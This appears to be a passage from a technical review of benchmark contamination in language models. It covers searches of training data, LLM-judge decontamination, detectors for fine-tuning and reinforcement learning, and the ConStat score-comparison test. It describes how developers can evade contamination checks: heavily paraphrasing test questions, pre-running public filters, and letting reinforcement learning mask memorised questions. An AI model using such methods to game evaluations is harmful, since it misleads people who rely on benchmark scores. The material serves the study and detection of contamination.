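The LLM Decontaminator caught over 97% of the ordinary paraphrases that Dekoninck and colleagues had used to evade likelihood tests. Dekoninck and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite the questions much more heavily. They searched the new versions with the LLM Decontaminator and with the strictest word-overlap rule they knew of, which flags any version that shares eight consecutive words with a test question. They dropped every question that either method flagged and trained Phi-2 on the rest. The table shows the detection rates before they dropped the flagged questions, and the gains in percentage points with five copies of each question.

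| Benchmark | Caught by judge | Caught by word overlap | Gain on seen questions | Gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.4% | 0.7% | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.2% | 0.1% | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| MMLU (part) | 11.9% | 0.7% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.9% | 0.1% | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Average | 28.1% | 0.4% | 8.0 | 5.9 |

With one copy of the heavily rewritten questions, the average gain on seen questions was about 4 points, compared with 10 for ordinary paraphrases. Except on TruthfulQA, the model improved about as much on unseen questions as on seen ones, and with one copy the unseen half gained slightly more (5.3 points). Heavy rewriting thus also changed what the model learned, which was apparently mostly how to answer this kind of question in general and little about the leaked questions themselves.

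The check is public, so an evasive developer can run it first and discard whatever it flags, as Dekoninck and colleagues did. The remaining data then passes completely, so the detection rates of 12 to 50% measure how much material the developer has to discard, not the chance of catching the developer. This applies to any check the developer knows about and can run. An evader who publishes the data still takes a risk, because testers can search it later with a better judge. But nobody has to publish training data, so in practice these searches mostly help developers who want to clean their own data.

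### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few recent models with public training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a random 1% of the model's pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach its solution. A harder problem counts as a duplicate if it contains the test question as a special case.

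The search followed the same steps as the LLM Decontaminator but checked many more candidates. The team embedded all the text and compared it with each test problem. For two programming benchmarks, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of each of five training datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 candidates per problem from each dataset, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

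Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises for beginners, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. The single closest match was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems but only 28% of CodeForces problems, so looking beyond the closest match made a much larger difference for CodeForces.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

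The team calls its prevalence figures lower bounds, because the judge misses many duplicates and most of the pretraining data went unsearched. This is less clear for the share of problems with *at least one* duplicate, which is very sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of pairs, independently of one another, then among 100 candidates it finds a false duplicate for

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

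of problems. The second judge presumably removed many such errors, but the published error rates describe the first. The MBPP result is safe either way, since about 40% of the candidates sampled for it were duplicates. CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each, so the 76% is less certain.

It also matters what kind of duplicates these were. The team had a language model sort 2,350 of the confirmed pairs.

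| Relation of the training item to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Paraphrases in the ordinary sense are a minority, and the largest group is a looser kind of duplicate. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for the greatest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The same well-known algorithm solves both, and a student who had learned it from a textbook would not have cheated on the exercise. A figure of 100% for MBPP therefore partly reflects how common beginners' exercises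 are. (Fine-tuning on artificial semantic duplicates did raise scores in the team's experiments, though not on every benchmark.)

### What developers' own filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had confirmed. The table gives the share of pairs that each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
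| GPT-4, shared 50-character stretch | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates are probably somewhat low, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data by word overlap and the search could find only what was left. Another overlap filter was unlikely to catch much of that. Still, a method that compares strings probably could not recognise that two different problems are solved by the same algorithm.

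The team also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. Among puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely reason. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Any of the overlap rules should have caught exact copies, so the filter presumably did not cover this benchmark or this dataset.

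The search didn't find duplicates for every benchmark. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, the closest training texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the team found no duplicates when they read them.

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what nine model releases disclosed about decontamination. Every method that the developers named compared strings, and those that searched for shared runs of words used runs of 10 to 20 words. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for similar meaning but didn't describe it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan of all the training data for shared runs of eight tokens and states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

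NVIDIA applied its judge to the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data for its new models and removed 20,671 items, 0.09% of the total. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that this small share of the data matched 6.0% of all the questions in 30 benchmarks, with matches in 22 of the benchmarks. These figures are only loosely comparable with those for Olmo 3, because NVIDIA removed an item only if the judge rated the contamination severe.

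### Searching a whole corpus for small changes

Spiesberger and colleagues could embed only 1% of the pretraining data. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a whole corpus, but with a narrower notion of similarity. The program represents each word as a vector and looks for passages whose words closely match the query's, one by one and in the same order, allowing for some added or missing words. The number of possible variants grows quickly with the length of the query, so the program builds them word by word and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of test searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

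To look for contamination, Yoneda and colleagues took the set $S$ of all ten-token stretches in a test question and computed the share with a close match in the corpus,

$$\eta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{softmatch}(s),$$

where softmatch is 1 if the corpus contains a sufficiently similar stretch and 0 otherwise. They flagged a question when $\eta$ reached 0.8. Of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, a search for exact matches flagged 338. The looser search added 36, and the researchers judged 29 of these genuine after reading them all. In 18 cases the text was nearly the same, with differences such as an added comma. In the other 11 the numbers had changed. One question from the mathematics benchmark MATH gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11 and asks for the larger, and the corpus contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

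This search could find only light edits, so its count of twenty-nine extra questions, though low beside the Olmo 3 results, isn't evidence that looser paraphrases are rare. The search compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", as Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge. It would probably also miss the paraphrase about Janet's ducks, in which "breakfast" becomes "her morning meal".

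### Closed data and accidental duplicates

These searches require published training data, so they can't establish how common duplicates are in the data behind the leading commercial models. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more duplicates there, because those datasets are larger and probably contain more synthetic text. That is plausible, but a company might also filter its data better than the Olmo team did, and outsiders can't check. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since this would punish its developers for their openness.

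A search also can't show whether anyone put a matching question in the training data on purpose. The question may even be older than the benchmark, if the benchmark's creators took a problem that was already circulating.

Language models can produce reworded test questions without anybody asking for them. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. One of these problems is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$. The OpenAI model may have seen HumanEval, or it may simply have produced a common exercise. The second explanation is plausible, because Yang and colleagues also found reworded versions of 18.9% of HumanEval's problems in a sample of The Stack, a collection of public code.

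Rewritten web text is a newer source of paraphrased test questions. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages, for example as tutorials, and pretrain on the results. If a page quotes a test question, the rewritten page may well contain a paraphrase of it.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study of this kind of rewriting, checked the rewritten documents for runs of ten words shared with a test question. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents (0.057%) contained one, and the study calls the contamination negligible. But a paraphrase usually shares no such run with the original question, so this check would usually miss a duplicate created by rewriting. The study also checked the original web pages, which is more useful because a question quoted word for word is easy to find before it is rewritten.

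Translation raises the same problem. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus that its developers machine-translated into 36 languages and released without decontaminating. They note that translated test questions can escape an overlap search and still inflate scores. In a separate experiment, they filtered the English source text before training to remove documents that overlapped with benchmarks. Models trained with and without this filter improved at about the same pace. Word-for-word copies in the source text seem to have mattered little there, but the filter would have left any paraphrases in both versions.

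## Experiments on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. Developers usually teach this by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, often from a stronger reasoning model, followed by reinforcement learning. Both stages make contamination harder to detect. A likelihood test needs the text the model trained on, but most benchmarks contain only questions and final answers, and developers rarely release the chains of thought they used. A model that trained on test questions during fine-tuning has also usually gone through reinforcement learning before outsiders test it.

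Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) worked around the missing text by having the suspect model write eight answers to each question. They ran the detector on each answer and averaged the results, assuming that a model is more confident when it answers a question it has seen. This worked better than scoring the question itself, which fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict. In one contaminated model, the loss test had an AUROC of 75% on the model's answers and 52% on the questions.

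### Reinforcement learning after contamination

Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on six benchmarks: OlympiadBench (674 mathematics problems), Minerva Math (272), GPQA Diamond (198), AMC 2023 (40), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition (30 each). They fine-tuned ordinary models on a general collection of reasoning examples mixed with half of each benchmark's questions, in their original wording and with solutions written by another model. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems that shared no run of 13 words with the benchmarks. The table gives average scores across the six benchmarks.

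| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean | Clean plus test questions | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| Contaminated | None | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Contaminated | Clean | 45.6% | 41.7% |

Contaminated fine-tuning added 8.8 points to the Qwen model's score. Wang and colleagues reported that 7.1 points of inflation remained after clean reinforcement learning, but their baseline was a clean model that had received no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that had received it, the inflation was 5.0 points (6.3 for Llama). Using the test questions only during reinforcement learning made little difference to the scores, though the training was short.

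Five of the ten detectors performed close to chance from the start, including the completion test and the test of how much a model's answers vary. The other five partly distinguished seen questions from unseen ones but did worse as reinforcement learning went on. The table shows their average AUROC on the Qwen model.

| Detector | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
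|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (ratio to a reference model) | 89.1% | 80.1% | 71.8% |
| Loss test | 75.5% | 61.3% | 50.8% |
| Min-K% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Max-K% (the most probable tokens) | 69.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Difference from a reference model | 65.5% | 60.1% | 61.0% |

The LiRA test here is named after the likelihood-ratio test of Carlini and colleagues but is much simpler. It divides the suspect model's average log-probability by that of a single reference model trained on similar reasoning data. A tester without such a model would have to rely on the weaker tests.

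Some of these figures are noisy because the benchmarks are small. Splitting an AIME set in half leaves 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, so a detector that guesses at random will score below 39% or above 61% about a third of the time. The average over all six benchmarks is steadier, with a standard error of about 3 points for a guessing detector, so a fall from 75% to 61% is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores also fell on the largest benchmark, OlympiadBench, where LiRA went from 85% to 74% after 64 steps and Min-K% from 69% to 55%.

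Reinforcement learning hides contamination much better in some cases than in others. On Llama, 64 steps lowered LiRA from 87% to 64%, and 156 steps lowered it to 55%. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 64 steps lowered it only from 88% to 85%, though the loss test fell ten points. Training hid even less on questions about law, history and similar subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the loss test fell from 94% to 89%. Longer training might have hidden more, and commercial reasoning models go through far more reinforcement learning than this. On a 3-billion-parameter model, 280 steps brought LiRA close to chance on the three smallest benchmarks, while the average score on all six rose from 28.8% to 31.7%.

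The model does not appear to have forgotten the test questions, since forgetting should have returned its score to the clean model's level, and most of the inflation remained. Further training does not by itself hide the contamination. When Wang and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on clean data instead, the detectors kept working and the average score rose slightly, to 47.5%.

### Why the difference between seen and unseen questions shrinks

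The reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the algorithm gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable.

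To keep training stable, the algorithm also limits how far a batch of answers can move the model, a technique called clipping. It tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once an update pushes this ratio past a set limit, the token contributes nothing more.

Wang and colleagues argue that clipping is what hides the contamination. Let $\ell_k(x)$ be the average loss on the model's *correct* answers to question $x$ after $k$ steps. They define the gap

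$$G_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{unseen}}[\ell_k(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \,\in\, \text{seen}}[\ell_k(x)].$$

Contaminated fine-tuning makes the gap between the loss on unseen and seen questions positive, because the model is more confident on questions it has seen. Suppose the average loss is 0.40 on unseen questions and 0.30 on seen ones, and reinforcement learning lowers these to 0.25 and 0.22. The model is now more confident on both, but the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.03, which makes the contamination much harder to detect with a likelihood test.

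For a small training step of size $\eta$, their theorem splits the change in a question's loss into two parts:

$$\Delta_x \approx -\eta\,\mu(x) + \eta\,\beta(x).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average push that training gives to correct answers, and this push lowers their loss. The second term, $\beta(x)$, is the covariance between an answer's loss and the push it receives. It is positive when improbable correct answers get the largest push. The model then writes these answers more often, which raises the average loss.

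The simplest form of reinforcement learning, rejection sampling, keeps the model's correct answers and fine-tunes the model on them. Both terms are larger for unseen questions, because the model has more left to learn there and its correct answers vary more. They roughly cancel, so the gap in loss between seen and unseen questions remains. Clipping mostly affects unlikely correct answers, because their probabilities change the most. This weakens the second term, especially for unseen questions, so loss falls further on unseen questions than on seen ones.

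To test this, the team trained the contaminated Qwen model with and without clipping and measured the loss test's AUROC, which had been 75.5% before any reinforcement learning.

| Training method | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection sampling | – | 77.5% |
| RAFT++ (rejection sampling with probability ratios) | 57.6% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 61.3% | 73.3% |

The results agree with the theory, but the comparison may not be quite fair. Each run lasted 64 steps or until just before the model collapsed. Because clipping is meant to prevent collapse, the runs without it may have been shorter, and shorter training hides less contamination. Plain rejection sampling is better evidence, because the loss test still scored 73.4% after 156 steps.

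The theory is idealised. It treats the model as a table with a separate entry for every situation, so learning about one question has no effect on any other. It also assumes that reinforcement learning uses the benchmark's own questions, both seen and unseen. The main experiment trained on other problems instead, which would leave the gap unchanged in a model of that kind. The argument also relies on judgements about which term is larger, some of them taken from the experiments. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, and the experiments support a role for clipping, but Wang and colleagues go further than the evidence when they call clipping the "root cause".

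### Contamination as the last training step

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues started from models that could already reason well. They fine-tuned each one with chains of thought on only the seen half of the benchmarks, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Starting model | Score before | Score after | AUROC, loss test | AUROC, LiRA |
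|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 60.2% | 65.6% |

Wang and colleagues describe these detection results as near random. The higher ones are probably better than chance but would be of little use in practice. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 65.6% would catch about 4% of seen questions while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones.

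The detectors failed because the models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen questions as on the seen ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned ways of solving this kind of problem instead of memorising particular solutions. AUROC can't detect a rise in confidence across the whole benchmark. A tester who had the model from before the last step could see the rise, so the team recommends that developers release these intermediate versions. But honest training on similar problems might produce the same rise.

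Detection was easier where answers needed less reasoning. The loss test reached 76% for the 14-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro questions outside science and mathematics, compared with 57% on programming problems. This suggests that long chains of thought are partly why detection is difficult, and some later detectors have the model answer without a chain of thought.

The inflation also depends on the rest of the training data. When the team mixed the seen questions with clean examples, the Llama-based model's score still rose to 55.3%, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell slightly to 53.7%.

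Neither set of experiments used paraphrased questions, so reinforcement learning is a second way to hide contamination. Unlike paraphrasing, it requires no extra work. A negligent developer who lets test questions into the fine-tuning data and then follows the usual training sequence may hide the contamination unintentionally. Wang and colleagues did not test whether adding paraphrasing would hide more of it.

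### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Several groups have since built detectors for questions that a model saw during reinforcement learning. Likelihood tests do badly here even when nobody tries to hide the contamination, because this training gives the model no fixed solution text to imitate. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures this on Qwen2-7B with questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the loss on the published solutions by 0.16 more for seen questions than for unseen ones. With reinforcement learning, the change in loss differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups.

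The new detectors instead check whether a model has settled on a few ways of solving a problem. Reinforcement learning tends to cause this, and the hypothesis is that it happens more with problems the model trained on.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, proposed the first of these detectors, Self-Critique. The model answers a question, then reads its own answer and has to solve the problem in a different way. For each token $t$ of both answers, the tester computes the entropy

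$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that point. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows with its uncertainty. If the two answers have similar sequences of entropies, the model has probably stuck to the same path, and the detector counts this as a sign of contamination. The tester needs token probabilities, but the three most probable tokens at each position are nearly enough.

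Tao and colleagues tested Self-Critique on the two AIME sets and two kinds of artificial logic puzzle. Its average AUROC was 70% on a Qwen model and 64% on a DeepSeek model, while the likelihood tests stayed around 50%. Self-Critique did better on GSM8K questions that showed fewer signs of being in the pretraining data, so contamination during pretraining can apparently hide later contamination.

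In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated the puzzle experiments with the same two starting models and got weaker results. Self-Critique scored 43% to 54%, compared with the 63% to 67% that Tao and colleagues had reported.

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that needs only the model's outputs. It samples 32 answers $o_1, \dots, o_{32}$ to a question and finds, for each one, the distance to the most similar other answer:

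$$\text{NN}_i = \min_{j \neq i} d(o_i, o_j).$$

The distance $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer answer. The detector's score is the average of the ten smallest values of $\text{NN}_i$, and a low score suggests contamination. Using only the smallest values allows for a model that repeats two or three different solutions.

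The average AUROC over eight models was 70%, ranging from 57% to 80%. On one model, paraphrasing the training questions before testing only changed the AUROC from 72% to 71%, which suggests that the narrowing depends on a problem's content rather than its wording.

The result may also have another explanation, because the seen problems for that model came from its training data and the unseen ones from other collections, such as AIME. If those collections are harder or differ in style, a detector could partly separate the two groups without detecting any effect of training. The perplexity test, a version of the loss test, also kept its accuracy after paraphrasing (63% before, 66% after), which would make sense if both tests were partly picking up a difference between the collections. The puzzle experiments, where the average over four models was 68%, are better controlled.

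A third approach compares the model with its version from just before reinforcement learning. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have both versions answer each question several times. They measure how much the success rate and token probabilities have changed, then combine the measurements with a small classifier. Its AUROC was between 71% and 84% on four Qwen models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 7% to 15% of seen questions, while none of the likelihood tests they tried caught more than 2%.

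This detector does best on questions where reinforcement learning changed how well the model solves them. Its AUROC was 77% to 94% on those questions, but only 49% to 55% on questions that both versions always answered correctly. This is because GRPO gives every answer a weight of zero when all the answers to a question are correct, so the model learns nothing from that question. Such questions don't inflate the score either, so missing them matters less for judging a score than for proving that a developer used the benchmark.

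Liu and colleagues tested their detector under favourable conditions. The tester had the weights of both versions of the model and could train the classifier on similar questions already labelled as seen or unseen. The detector also started close to chance and improved only as the gap between the model's success rates on seen and unseen questions grew, during training runs of up to 60 passes over the data. Both sets of questions came from the MATH benchmark's test set, and completion tests suggest that Qwen2.5 models had already seen some of those questions in pretraining.

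Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, test for contamination using the model's internal representations, which requires access to its weights. They remove a key piece of information from a question and measure how much the representation changes, compared with the change for similar questions. They also measure whether these changes point in the same direction and how much the representation varies when they reword the question. The detector's AUROC was 63%, 80% and 54% on three released models, compared with 70%, 44% and 42% for Self-Critique, so neither was consistently better. Each figure comes from only 30 seen and 30 unseen problems, and the seen problems again come from different collections than the unseen ones.

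| Detector | What the tester needs | AUROC in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Outputs and some token probabilities | 64% and 70% (averages for two models) |
| Similarity of sampled answers | Outputs only | 57–80% |
| Comparison with the earlier version | Weights of both versions, labelled questions | 71–84% |
| LaRA | Weights, some clean questions | 54–80% |

None of these groups tested its detector on a model that saw the benchmark during supervised fine-tuning and then went through clean reinforcement learning, the case where Wang and colleagues found the largest lasting inflation. Zhang and colleagues came closest, testing a model trained on a reasoning model's solutions. They got an AUROC of 76% on the questions those solutions answered, but the unseen questions were again a separate set, and no reinforcement learning followed. Comparing the model with an earlier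 version would also be a problem, because the version from just before reinforcement learning would already be contaminated.

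## Comparing a model's score with its score on a similar benchmark

The detectors described so far look for traces of test questions in a model or its training data. A tester can instead check whether the model does as well on similar questions. If a model does very well on GSM8K but poorly on similar arithmetic problems, its GSM8K score is a poor guide to its arithmetic ability, whatever was in its training data. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) turned this idea into a statistical test in *ConStat*. All three had worked on the Evasive Augmentation Learning experiments, published three months earlier, and they meant the test to withstand that kind of evasion.

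ConStat defines contamination as an inflated benchmark score that does not carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. By this definition, a model can be contaminated without having trained on any test questions, for example if its developer tried hundreds of versions and released the one with the best score. Training on every test question does not count as contamination if the resulting gain carries over. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that the usual definition, the presence of test questions in the training data, has lost much of its meaning because web-scale training data almost certainly contains some.

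The test uses only scores, so keeping the model's probability for the benchmark's exact wording low doesn't help a developer pass. The developer passes only if the model's improvement on the benchmark carries over to whatever questions the tester uses for comparison.

### Predicting one score from the other

The tester scores the suspect model on the original benchmark $D$ and on a *reference benchmark* $D_{\text{ref}}$, a second set of similar questions. The two scores are not directly comparable, because one set may be harder. Even rewording the questions can change their difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

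ConStat corrects for difficulty with a group of reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 well-known open models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random. Let $F_D(x)$ be the share of reference models that score at most $x$ on the original benchmark, and $F_{D_{\text{ref}}}(x)$ the same share on the reference benchmark. The curve

$$H(x) = F_D^{-1}\big(F_{D_{\text{ref}}}(x)\big)$$

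then predicts a model's score on the original from its score $x$ on the reference benchmark. A model that ranks in the middle of the group on one should rank in the middle on the other.

Suppose three reference models score 40%, 60% and 80% on the reference benchmark, and 20%, 45% and 37% on the original. ConStat sorts each list separately, so it pairs 40 with 20, 60 with 37 and 80 with 45. It then fits a smooth curve to these points. Sorting keeps one model with uneven results from distorting the curve.

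The estimated effect of contamination on model $M$ is its actual score minus its predicted score:

$$\delta = S_D(M) - H\big(S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)\big).$$

In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72%, so $\delta$ is 35 points.

ConStat uses bootstrapping to check whether chance could explain the gap. It redraws both the reference models and the questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes $\delta$ many times. When the tester tests only whether $\delta$ is above zero, the *p*-value amounts to the share of recomputed values that exceed twice the original estimate. In the illustration, the *p*-value is 0.01%, so about one redraw in 10,000 gave a $\delta$ above 70 points.

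Dekoninck and colleagues tested this design on simulated clean models, in situations they had chosen to make simpler tests fail. Subtracting one score from the other gave false alarms when the benchmarks differed in difficulty, and a linear correction gave false alarms when the relation between the scores was curved. ConStat's *p*-values stayed reliable. However, the simulated model being tested always had exactly the same ability on both benchmarks, while real models have uneven strengths even when they are clean. The *p*-value accounts for chance in the choice of questions and reference models, but not for this unevenness. A low *p*-value therefore shows that a gap exists, but not that such gaps are rare among clean models.

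### Three kinds of reference benchmark

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination by how far the inflated score carries over. Each kind requires a different reference benchmark.

| Kind | Reference benchmark | Meaning of a high $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | New questions of the same type | The gain covers the benchmark's own questions, but not new ones like them |
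| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | The gain does not reach beyond this type of question |

The researchers consider contamination worst when a model's score depends on the exact wording of the questions, and by far the mildest when the score doesn't carry over to another benchmark. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to reword the questions and write about 1,000 new ones for each of four benchmarks, which cost around $300 in total. To compare scores across benchmarks, they paired GSM8K with MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics), ARC-Challenge with SciQ (science questions) and HellaSwag with LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. They did not choose a partner for MMLU.

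### The control study

To test ConStat on models they knew were contaminated, Dekoninck and colleagues trained Phi-2 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on half of each benchmark. They varied how, and how much, they trained each model, and discarded nine of the 70 models because training had gone wrong. They had trained 46 of the remaining 61 on the original wording and 15 on paraphrases.

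With new questions as the reference benchmark, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 models (98.4%). The best rival, Min-K%, detected 70.5%, even though the team had tuned its threshold on unseen questions, which a real tester would not have. The published percentages imply that Min-K% detected 39 of the 46 models trained on the original wording but only 4 of the 15 trained on paraphrases. At its recommended threshold of 0.85, the test that compares a question with its rewrites detected 10 models, none of them trained on paraphrases.

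With reworded questions as the reference benchmark, ConStat detected 89.1% of the models trained on the original wording, only slightly more than the 84.8% that Min-K% detected. This version of the test did not flag models trained on paraphrases. The table shows some of the GSM8K results, in percentage points. The true effect is the model's score on the half it trained on minus its score on the other half.

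| Model and training | True effect | $\delta$, reworded questions | $\delta$, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, heavy, original wording | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2, heavy, paraphrases | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2, light, original wording | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama 2, light, paraphrases | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |
| Phi-2, heavy, original wording | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, heavy, paraphrases | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |
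| Phi-2, light, original wording | 12.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-2, light, paraphrases | 6.3 | −2.7 | 6.9 |

After ConStat adjusted for difficulty, the models trained on paraphrases scored slightly higher on the reworded benchmark than on the original. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training paraphrases and the reworded benchmark.

Across all four benchmarks, the estimates from new questions followed the true effects closely ($r^2 = 0.94$) but were slightly too high. For 17 of the 18 GSM8K models, the estimate exceeded the true effect, by about 4 points on average. One possible reason is that training on half of GSM8K also helped with the other half, but helped less with GPT-4 Turbo's imitations. A 4-point error hardly matters when $\delta$ is 50, but it does matter for a released model with a $\delta$ of 5.

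The one model that ConStat missed was a lightly trained Phi-2 with a true effect of 6 points. The study measured false alarms less thoroughly, because all 61 models were contaminated. The released data include two models trained only on official training questions. Xiao and Cheng found no sign of contamination in either, but two models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

### How much a reworded test misses

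Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the models from the control study with a simpler measure, the score on the original questions minus the score on the reworded ones, corrected for the same gap in a clean model. They detected contamination in none of the eight models in their paraphrase condition. When they compared scores on the reworded questions with scores on the new ones, those models had an average excess of 33 points.

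A comparison with reworded questions also misses much of the effect of training on the *original* wording. Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured this in *CleanScore* on four small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a random 100 of 200 GSM8K questions, mixed with other data. They then compared the change in score on these questions with the change on the other 100, which removes the general effects of fine-tuning. The table gives averages over four training runs per model, in percentage points.

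| Model | Gain on the wording it trained on | Gain on unseen paraphrases | Difference a tester would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the gain carried over to paraphrases, so a test that compares scores on the two wordings would miss it. The 95% interval is wide, from 50% to 113%. For StableLM, the difference was in the wrong direction.

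In ConStat's control study, the reworded test measured somewhat more of the effect. Among the GSM8K models detected as contaminated, $\delta$ was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones, so the reworded test measured a little under half of the effect. Some of those models had trained much more heavily on the benchmark, which probably made more of their gain depend on the exact wording.

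Multiple-choice questions create another difficulty, because a model trained on them can pick the right answer by recognising its text. When Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned StableLM on ARC-Challenge questions with their correct answers, its score rose by 49 points on the originals and by 51 on versions with reworded questions but the same answer options. Rewording the options too cut the gain to 24 points. ConStat rewords both questions and options, so it should detect part of such an effect.

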